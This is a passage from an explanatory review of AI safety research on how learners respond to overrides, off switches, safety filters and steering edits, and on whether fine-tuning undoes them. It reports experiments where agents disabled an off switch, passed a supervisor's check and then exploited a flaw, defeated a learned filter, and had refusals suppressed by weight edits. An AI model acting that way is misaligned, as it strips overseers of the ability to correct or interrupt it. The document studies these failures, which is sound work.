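|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
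| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task would earn 1.8. Q-learning did much worse because it valued the real task at 3, the reward for a successful exploit, even though the supervisor nearly always forced an abort. Empirical Sarsa used the executed action, the abort, so it valued the real task at about −3 and chose the simulation. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which passed the supervisor's check and then exploited the flaw during the real task, but they needed orders of magnitude more training than the other methods.

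Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low rewards, because their behaviour made the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes two further environments that Langlois and Everitt used in slightly altered form. In the first, a robot on its way to a goal must pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. The robot can take a longer route to a button that disables this off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random actions then replace 90% of the ones the policy picks.

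Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but left the off switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa was not consistent with the off switch, as some runs alternated between strategies during training.

Each algorithm therefore got one environment right and the other wrong. An engineer wants the robot to learn to avoid damaging itself but not to learn to avoid its off switch. Both damage and interruption reach the learner as a difference between the action it picked and the action that was carried out, so an algorithm that ignores such differences accepts interruption but also fails to protect itself.

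Langlois and Everitt describe a partial solution, in which the engineer chooses which action to record for each kind of override. If the training data contain the action the robot picked before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and would learn to avoid the bottle. The engineer can still record executed actions for the off switch. The solution requires knowing in advance which overrides the robot should ignore, and it works only when an override depends on what the policy would do in the current state. It doesn't work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, which checks what the policy would do in a different state.

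Another approach is to change the agent's goal. In a gridworld based on the off-switch environment, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that agents using standard methods failed to accept shutdown, whereas an agent with a specially constructed goal accepted it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent that simply maximises it meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment that includes a shutdown action and a way to tamper with the reward.

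### Safe interruptibility

The work on modified actions generalises an earlier result from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). In that paper's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to switch the robot off and carry it in. Those interruptions lower the reward for working outside, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended that.

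They write an interrupted policy as a mixture:

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Here π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as standing still. I(s) specifies whether an interruption should begin in state s, and θ limits how often one actually begins. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with θ rising towards 1 over time.

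Orseau and Armstrong give a two-state example in which Sarsa fails. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the learner there. Action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, where a earns 1 again but an interruption forces b, which earns 0. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If θ is at least 0.5, the value of a falls to 1.75 or less. Ordinary Sarsa updates with the executed action, so it learns to stay in state 1, where it is not interrupted. Q-learning still learns to choose a. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by sampling a′ from π instead of using the executed action, as Virtual Sarsa does. They also prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic, computable environment.

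Leike and colleagues attributed the difference in how algorithms respond to overrides to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, while an on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns about the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action it uses in its update.

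All these results depend on continued exploration. Orseau and Armstrong let θ rise over time, for example as 1 − 1/log t, but keep it below 1 at every finite time, because a learner that is always interrupted in the same place can't find out what it would otherwise have earned there. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) describes a gridworld agent that may move right only after two consecutive moves up. In the two lowest rows the agent can never move right, so its estimates for that move may stay wrong. A rule against two consecutive moves right does less harm, because the agent can reach the same cell by another route and try the move then. In the shop, a filter that caught every refund promise would leave Q-learning with no data on what refunds earn.

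### Learning under a shield

Robots often train with a shield (also called a safety filter), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter need not reduce performance. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would make it impossible to guarantee safety from then on. The learner treats the filter as part of its environment. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes then also converges with the filter on, and the resulting policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating ahead allowed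 no safety violations, and final rewards matched or exceeded those from training without a filter.

The proof concerns the policy and filter together, so the policy alone may still propose unsafe actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why training may not remove them. Their filter replaces an unsafe action u with the nearest safe action Φ(u). The two then have the same consequences, so

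Q(s, u) = Q(s, Φ(u))

and training gets no signal to move from u towards Φ(u). They call this action aliasing. If the shop's filter replaced each refund promise with the correct explanation of the warranty, both proposals would earn 2, and the model would have no reason to stop promising refunds. A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to ‖u − Φ(u)‖², the squared size of the correction.

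In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a space with obstacles while a filter prevented collisions. They then ran the policies without the filter and measured the percentage of episodes with a collision. The algorithms included soft actor-critic (SAC), which can overvalue unsafe actions because the filter prevents the collisions they would cause, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learned only from executed actions. In some runs they added distillation, training the policy to copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collision states.

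| Training method | 3 robots, as in training | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |

Recording executed actions prevented most of the collisions among three robots but none of those among sixteen. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so the data contained no examples of escaping a crowded near-collision. A comparison method that added safety terms to SAC's reward, including a penalty for interventions, still led to collisions in 44% of episodes with three robots. Distillation also worked on real drones, which completed 17 of 18 flights without a filter and without contact.

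Other recent work keeps the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies to avoid unnecessary overrides and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* (2026) similarly lets a policy adapt to a learned filter's interventions, with no safety term in the reward. A learned filter brings a different risk because it makes mistakes while it is still improving. *RECREG* (2026) warns that a policy can get stuck proposing unsafe but highly rewarded actions if a shield lets them through early in training, and changes the Bellman update to prevent this. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter.

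Overrides can also be temporary. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the modified-action process to drones with incomplete information and adds, at each step, a probability that the supervisor hands control back.

### Which objective language-model training resembles

The reinforcement learning algorithms in RLHF are mostly policy-gradient methods. In the simplest kind, a response u with score r moves the weights in the direction r·∇log π(u), which makes responses with high scores more likely. Suppose a filter f replaces the response before customers rate it. The expected score is then the sum of π(u)·r(f(u)) over all responses, and its gradient is the average of

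r(f(u))·∇log π(u)

This is exactly the policy-gradient update if the training software records what the model proposed. Such training therefore most resembles direct reward maximisation and takes account of the filter. Q-learning ignores overrides because it assumes that the best action will be available at the next step, which policy-gradient training does not assume. RLHF also usually scores a complete response once, so there may be no next step. In a one-step task, only direct reward maximisation responds to the override, and all three objectives that use Q ignore it.

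This classification is an inference, since none of the proofs about modified actions covers policy gradients. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible, while Leike and colleagues listed policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible. Markgraf and colleagues supported the inference for one family of algorithms, those with a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only the value of states. They proved that such an algorithm makes the same updates whether engineers treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They did not extend the analysis to PPO, which many RLHF systems use.

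In one experiment, Langlois and Everitt gave learners three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and an override that made an action less likely the more the policy favoured it. Evolution strategies adapted and earned 0.55 on average. The three algorithms that use Q always picked the first action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, earned −0.54 and behaved unlike the others. Langlois and Everitt did not explain this result, but the override in this test changed the action probabilities, so there was no separate proposed action to record. An update that uses the executed action a with ∇log π(a) does not follow the gradient of the expected reward; it would need ∇log P_A(a | π, s).

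A steering vector also changes probabilities directly, so the outcome may depend on whether the software calculates them with the vector on. If it does, training optimizes the steered model's reward and can compensate for the vector. If the software generates replies with the vector on but calculates probabilities with it off, the theory gives no general prediction. DPO fits none of the four objectives exactly, because it learns from recorded pairs of answers. If those pairs contain the text customers received, DPO can also make the filter's replacements more likely.

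The convergence proofs also apply only to tabular learners, which store a separate value for every combination of state and action. A language model uses the same weights for every text, so training on conversations where the filter intervened can also change replies in conversations where it never does. Training may also stop long before a model has found the policy with the highest reward, as the slow progress of evolution strategies suggests. More training, or the ability to edit its own permission rules, could lead an agent to respond to the override later, even if early tests found no response.

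## Experiments that fine-tune a model after steering has been built into it

A company may fine-tune a language model for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and only experiments can show whether that is enough to cancel a steering edit. Glass and colleagues ran such an experiment by editing the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the edit was meant to shorten the models' answers, and another to suppress refusals of harmful requests. The researchers then trained all the weights of each edited model on ordinary data and measured how much of the new behaviour and of the edit itself remained.

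### How a brevity direction becomes a weight edit

To find a direction for brevity, Glass and colleagues took prompts that invite long answers, such as "Explain the stock market", and recorded the model's activations with and without an added request for a very brief summary. The direction d is the difference of means, scaled to length one. They strengthened brevity by enlarging the part of the activation that already lies along d:

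h′ = h + a·d(d·h)

With a = 0.5, that part grows by half. The activation is a sum of contributions, each of which comes from a matrix W that multiplies an input z. For one contribution, h = Wz, and so

h′ = Wz + a·ddᵀWz = (W + a·ddᵀW)z

An engineer can therefore replace W once with W′ = W + a·ddᵀW, much as one would to remove a direction. Suppose d is (1, 0) and the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 3). With a = 0.5, the first row becomes (3, 1.5) and the second stays the same. For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (3, 3) to (4.5, 3).

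This does not work for a constant offset, because W′z would have to equal Wz + αd for every z, but when z is zero the left side is zero and the right side is αd. Some networks add a fixed vector, called a bias, after the multiplication. A bias could store the offset, but Glass and colleagues edit only the matrices. Their amplification method also cannot add brevity to an activation that contains none (d·h = 0), whereas an offset can.

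The strength a varied from layer to layer. An optimisation program tried 200 combinations of strengths to find ones that shortened the model's answers with little change in its output on harmless prompts. Setting a to 1 in every layer had produced garbled text in early tests.

### Separate measures for the behaviour and the edit

Glass and colleagues call the surviving share of the behaviour preservation:

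P = (L_base − L_ft)/(L_base − L_steer)

L_base, L_steer and L_ft are the mean answer lengths before steering, after steering and after fine-tuning. P is 1 if the whole effect survives and 0 if answers return to their original length. It is above 1 if fine-tuning shortens the answers further, and negative if they end up longer than before steering. For refusals, the same formula uses refusal rates.

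Across the five models, answers averaged 107.8 tokens before steering, 60.7 after it and 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning. These means give

P = (107.8 − 68.6)/(107.8 − 60.7) = 39.2/47.1 ≈ 0.83

Glass and colleagues report 0.73 because they calculate P for each model and then average the five results, which gives every model equal weight. The calculation from mean lengths gives more weight to models whose answers steering shortened by more tokens. Steering removed 84.7 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B's answers, where P was 1.18, but only 13.7 tokens from Qwen3-14B's, where P was 0.29, so the calculation from means counts the Llama result about six times as heavily as the Qwen result.

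Two further measures concern the weights. The length of the vector dᵀW, written ‖dᵀW‖, shows how strongly a matrix writes along d. The vector recovery ratio is the share of the edit's effect on this strength that training has undone:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)/(‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

If amplification raised the strength from 10 to 15 and training lowered it to 14.9, ρ would be 0.02. But ρ compares only sizes, so training could rearrange the weights along d without changing it. The reversal fraction compares the changes entry by entry. If E is the change that steering made to the matrix and U is the change that fine-tuning made afterwards, then

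rev = −⟨U, E⟩/‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The fraction is 1 if U exactly cancels E, and 0 if the two changes have nothing in common.

### How much of the behaviour survived

The table gives preservation for each model. "Supervised" and "RLHF" refer to the fine-tuning that followed the edit.

| Model | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, RLHF | Refusal suppression, supervised | Refusal suppression, RLHF |
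|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.03 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Refusal suppression lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. Steering cut the mean refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The rate then rose to 61% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 7% after RLHF.

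Glass and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison of the two training methods, because the datasets and settings also differed. The supervised runs lasted 1,024 steps, and the RLHF runs about 420 steps with a learning rate one-tenth as high. The supervised dataset, OpenOrca, included refusals among its example answers, which Glass and colleagues estimate made up about 0.1% of the data (roughly 260 of 262,144 examples). The RLHF runs used only prompts, and a reward model gave harmful answers low scores. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model writes, and the steered models rarely wrote refusals, which may be another reason so few refusals returned.

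To check that steering caused the differences, Glass and colleagues also trained models without the edit. Supervised training raised the unsteered models' mean refusal rate from 90% to 94%, so steered models that had lost the edit should also have ended near 94%, but their mean was 61%. By this comparison, about 39% of the steering effect survived, more than the 31% in the table. The unsteered SOLAR model rose from 60% to 79%, while the steered one finished at 62%, so its preservation score of −0.04 understates the edit's remaining effect. In the brevity experiments, unsteered models averaged 95.9 tokens after RLHF, compared with 59.4 for steered ones. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity under supervised training, so some of the shortening in the Llama models may have come from training on OpenOrca.

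Glass and colleagues attribute the losses of steered behaviour to how strongly the training data opposed it. This explains why refusals returned, since OpenOrca contained examples of them, and why brevity survived in the three Llama models. It does not explain why SOLAR lost all of its brevity when little in the data directly opposed it. They did not test their explanation directly by varying the number of refusals in the training data.

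### How much of the edit survived

The edit hardly changed in any of the 20 runs. The vector recovery ratio averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 1.86%. The reversal fraction averaged 0.09% and reached its maximum of 0.79% in SOLAR's refusal edit after supervised training, the run in which the behaviour had returned completely. Across runs, the correlation between recovery of behaviour and recovery of the vector was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

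Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction, d, about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but it did not restore what the edit had removed. In the six runs where Glass and colleagues could make the comparison directly, the cosine between the new change along d and the original weights along d averaged 0.071. A cosine of 1 would mean pure restoration, and 0 would mean the two were at right angles. Two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so fine-tuning probably tended slightly towards restoring the original weights, but far too little to explain the return of refusals.

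A behaviour can return in this way if it depends on more than one part of the model. Suppose the length of an answer depends on the sum of two internal signals, 8 and 2. An edit halves the first, and the sum falls from 10 to 6. Training then raises the second signal to 6, which brings the sum back to 10 although the edit is still in place. If the online shop embedded its steering against flattery, it would have to test the replies again to detect this kind of override, because checking the weights for the edit would not reveal it.

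Glass and colleagues conclude that training worked around the edit and did not erase it. Their measurements support this for the attention output and MLP output matrices, the two groups they examined. They did not measure the matrices that decide which tokens attend to which, and the reversal fraction cannot detect a nonlinear cancellation. They expect the edit to survive LoRA as well but did not test this. They also did not trace how refusals returned. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier abstract of the study, suggested that fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways". The full paper leaves open whether training built new pathways or strengthened old ones.

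### Elasticity and the return of earlier behaviour

Several studies of ordinary fine-tuning, without steering, have examined how earlier behaviour returns. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use the word elasticity for a model's tendency to go back to its pre-training behaviour when somebody fine-tunes it after alignment training. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since better prediction of a text allows a shorter encoding of it. Under an assumption about how the data are distributed, they prove that a small amount of new training worsens the fit to each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

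|D₁|·Δ₁ ≈ |D₂|·Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in fit. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less. If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen by about 10,000 times the change in fit to the pre-training data.

Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on the outputs of the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores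 but lost them faster. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) examines individual training examples and associates the strongest return towards earlier behaviour with those that differ most from the aligned model's predictions.

Elasticity does not straightforwardly explain the return of refusals in the steered models. Those models had learned to refuse mainly in alignment training, so a pull towards their pre-trained behaviour should have weakened refusals further. Ji and colleagues also measured outputs and losses, which cannot show how a behaviour returns inside the model.

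Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account that fits better. Let p be the model's probability of giving a safe answer. In their simplest case, where training on one token affects only that token's score, a small step of supervised training changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p)·(drive + rebound), where rebound = −p·A + (1 − p)·B

The drive depends on the new training data, while the rebound depends only on the current model. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of each next token among safe answers, and B is the same sum for unsafe ones. Suppose p = 0.9, every safe answer starts with the same word (A = 1), and unsafe answers start with either of two equally likely words (B = 0.5). The rebound is then −0.85. If safe answers instead start with any of ten equally likely words, A is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.04. Narrow training should therefore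 wear off faster. Huang and colleagues compared four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed template to many styles, and found that models with narrower training did lose safety faster, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

Huang and colleagues also trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back to their starting score, and then repeated the first training. Models with more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster, even though they had all scored about the same just before relearning. They therefore advise against auditing a model by its behaviour alone. The steered models had learned to refuse before the edit, so some of that learning may have persisted, and a few hundred refusals may have been enough to revive it. This would explain why they recovered so quickly, but it is an inference, and Huang and colleagues did not test steering.

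### Whether knowledge edits survive fine-tuning

Knowledge editing is the closest parallel to embedded steering. An engineer calculates a small change to some MLP weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question, and later training may remove that change. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, datasets, editing methods and fine-tuning methods. Most edits weakened, but the amount varied as much between models as it did with steering. Full fine-tuning after 1,000 edits with the AlphaEdit method lowered the edits' success rate from 99.3% to 99.0% in GPT-J and from 93.2% to 24.4% in Llama 2.

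Cheng and colleagues also restricted training to certain layers. In Llama 2, after 1,000 edits on a different dataset, the new answer was more probable than the original in every case. Training only the layers without edits reduced the share of such cases to 60.3%, even though it left the edited weights unchanged. Training all layers reduced the share only to 90.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disturbs the edits more. Glass and colleagues had to infer that training can cancel an edit's effect from elsewhere in the model, but this result shows it directly.

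Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing layers can help preserve edits. They edited single facts in one layer of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. When they then trained only the layers after the 40th, the model retained the edited facts as well as it retained facts from pre-training. The two studies may disagree because they differ in the number of edits and in how close the trained layers were to the edits.

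When fine-tuning removes an edit, the answer that replaces it gives some evidence of how the edit was lost. In one of Wen and Zhang's examples, GPT-2 XL correctly named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. They used the editing method ROME to change the answer to Apple, which then had a probability of 99.2%. They next fine-tuned the model on web text from which they had removed related passages. Afterwards, the top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google, with neither Apple nor Microsoft among them. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which editing changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia and fine-tuning then changed it to London, although some of their other edits did revert to the original answer.

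Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old facts were still present after editing, whereas Wen and Zhang concluded that ROME was good at erasing them. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets a small share of the edited weights to zero, then applied it to edits not used in training. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of ROME edits. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The edits had suppressed the old facts by making later layers attend too strongly to the new signal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a related effect when engineers update a fact by fine-tuning. The model may give the new answer but accept both the old and the new one as correct when asked to check them.

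Together, these studies suggest that fine-tuning can leave an old route closed even when the route is intact. The behaviors that return depend on the fine-tuning data and on which answers are already likely. Refusals were more likely to return because OpenOrca contained examples of them, while Wen and Zhang had removed the related text from their data.

### Identifying the route

Researchers have traced routes in other settings. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) compares a model's circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task, before and after training on arithmetic. The task studied was keeping track of the properties of things described earlier in a text. The same circuit carried out this task in both models, and most of the improvement came from one step within it, which is good evidence that training reused an existing route.

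Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found that retraining restored a removed ability in a different part of the model. They took small models that could recognise names, disabled the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names, and retrained the models. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, a standard accuracy score (F1) fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then recovered to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. Place names were now represented in earlier layers, often by neurons that had already responded to similar concepts.

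For embedded steering, researchers could first find the circuit for answer length in the original model and again after the behaviour had returned. A large overlap would indicate reuse. To test whether the overlapping parts cause the recovery, they could copy activations from the recovered model into the steered one, a few components at a time, and see which lengthen the answers. They could also disable those components before fine-tuning. If answer length then took much longer to recover, training had depended on those components. Holmov and colleagues did something similar when they applied their mask before editing, which cut the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

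Applying the original vector again would show whether the behaviour still depends on the old direction. Glass and colleagues suspect it might not, as in defences where engineers deliberately train a model so that steering along one direction stops working. A probe that reads that direction could then become unreliable too. They recommend steering at run time where possible, because engineers can recalculate the vector after each round of training. They also recommend retesting embedded edits whenever the weights change, including after quantisation, because the order in which engineers edit, compress and unlearn can also matter.

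Researchers could also subtract the edit E after fine-tuning. SOLAR's answers averaged 126.5 tokens before steering, 72.1 after steering and 128.2 after supervised training. If removing E made the answers much longer than 128 tokens, training had probably compensated for the edit by building an offset against it. If the length hardly changed, the recovered behaviour would no longer depend on the part of the model that the edit had altered.

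## Experiments that steer a model while it is being fine-tuned

Glass and colleagues kept their steering edit in place during and after training. Other researchers add a steering vector only during fine-tuning and remove it before testing the model. If training compensates for a control, the weights should contain an offset against the vector, and removing the vector should expose it. A one-variable mathematical model predicts the size and direction of this offset.

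### Compensation with one variable

The one-variable model restates the earlier equation for flattery under steering as a series of updates. Let w be the amount of a trait that the weights produce, c a fixed amount that steering adds, and t the amount of the trait in the training data. Each update is

w ← w + η(t − w − c)

Here η is the step size and w + c is the output. As before, training stops when w + c = t, so w ends at t − c.

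Each update closes a fraction η of the remaining gap. If η is 0.1, the gap after n steps is 0.9ⁿ of its original size. Since 0.9²² is about 0.098, training closes 90% of the gap in about 22 steps. The table shows the result when w starts at 0 and t = 1.

| Steering offset c | Final w | Output with steering on | Output with steering off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
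| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With c = 1, the vector supplies the whole trait, so training leaves w at 0 and the trait is absent once the engineers remove the vector. If c = −1, training raises w to 2, which offsets the vector while it is on but leaves the model with double the trait once it is off. The online shop risks this outcome if its vector against flattery stays on during the Sunday training. Its engineers could instead use what researchers call preventative steering, where they steer the model towards flattery on Sunday and remove that vector before customers return.

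### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed the same procedure to test the method independently:

1. The model answers questions that invite the trait, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be a helpful assistant.
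2. A second model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair of answers if the evil one scores at least 50 and the other scores less.
3. They take the difference of means between the evil and the helpful answers, using the activations at every token of each answer. This gives a vector v for each layer.
4. During fine-tuning, they add εv to the output of one layer at every token, where ε sets the strength. The vector stays fixed and only LoRA weights change.
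5. They remove the vector and test the model.

Grant and colleagues used supervised learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. They then asked the model 20 new questions, ten times each, and had another model score the answers.

| Steering strength ε during training | Evil score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

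At ε = 2, a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the vector's direction matters.

In the one-variable model, the final value t − c doesn't depend on where w starts, so preventative steering should also remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues tested this by taking a model they had already trained to an evil score of 91.7 and training it further on the same malicious data. With ε = 9, the score ended 88.4 points lower than without steering. At every strength they tried on both models, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction for a model that started without the trait, which closely matches the prediction.

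### Learning new facts

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared preventative steering with runtime steering on a useful training task. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 conversations for each fact. The training also made the model hallucinate, or make things up, more often. They had expected this because new facts and invented ones both lie outside the model's earlier training data, and learning to state one may encourage the other.

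They then increased each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level.

| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 93% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then runtime steering | 2.0 | 37% |

Runtime steering also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while preventative steering largely preserved it. A runtime vector acts on every answer, including correct answers about new facts. Preventative steering leaves no vector in the finished model, but it still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points.

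Chen and Arditi also steered the model towards unwanted traits while training it on ordinary medical conversations. Fitting such data does not require more of these traits. The one-variable model therefore predicts that w should fall below its starting value, and it did. Sycophancy and hallucination scores dropped from a low baseline to about zero, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

### Where one variable is not enough

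The one-variable model is much worse at predicting how strong the steering must be. It predicts that, before training, the output fits the data best when c = t, and that steering at that strength prevents the trait completely. Grant and colleagues found that the vector improved the untrained model's predictions of the malicious text most at ε = 0.75, but the evil score after training was still 63.3 at ε = 1 and 33.3 at ε = 2.

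Measurements of the activations suggest that this happened because the model learned some of the malicious behavior along directions other than v. Ordinary fine-tuning on the malicious data increased the model's average activation along v by 5.7. Training with ε = 2 reduced it by 7.0, measured with the vector off, so the weights had more than compensated for the vector, as the one-variable model predicts when c is larger than t. But the model trained this way still gave many malicious answers.

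Grant and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model. They removed its component along v at every layer for one pass through the data, without any steering. The evil score reached 89.6, compared with 90.0 when they left the gradient alone. Training can therefore teach the trait even when the gradient has no component along v. Forcing that component to point away from the trait lowered the score to 0.5, so its direction still matters. Doing this for more than one pass made the model's text incoherent.

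Preventative steering can also block useful learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, so that the data taught a harmless style along with the malice. Without steering, 99.4% of the letters in the model's later answers were capitals, compared with 50.8% when steering at ε = 2 and 11.5% at ε = 3. This is cross-coupling, since a vector aimed at malice also affected capitalization.

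Preventative steering worked much less well against hallucination than against malice. It lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 99.2 to 98.5 in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Chen and Arditi had brought hallucination back to its original level, but they steered every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues steered one. The training data also differed, so the number of layers may not fully explain the difference in results.

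### Side effects on refusals

Tests of a trait, general knowledge and coherence can all miss a change in safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination while steering one layer towards that trait at strengths from 0 to 3. In addition to these tests, they used three benchmarks of harmful requests.

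Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths. But the hallucination vector had a large effect on refusals. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded.

| Model | HarmBench success, no steering | HarmBench success, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
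| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Harmful compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, although hallucination stayed at 70% or more. Most of the fall came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model.

Tang and colleagues suggest that much of this effect may come from preventing damage the training data would otherwise cause. Without steering, 61% of the harmful requests succeeded against Llama after training on hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on sycophancy data. The hallucination vector may make the model more likely to answer any request, so training with the vector on no longer needs to build that tendency into the weights. The weights would then be compensating for the vector's effect on a second behaviour, which nobody had chosen to steer.

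Even with this improvement, compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark, XSTest, levelled off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one.

For sycophancy, the results differed between benchmarks. In Llama, success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%. The score on a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%, but unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

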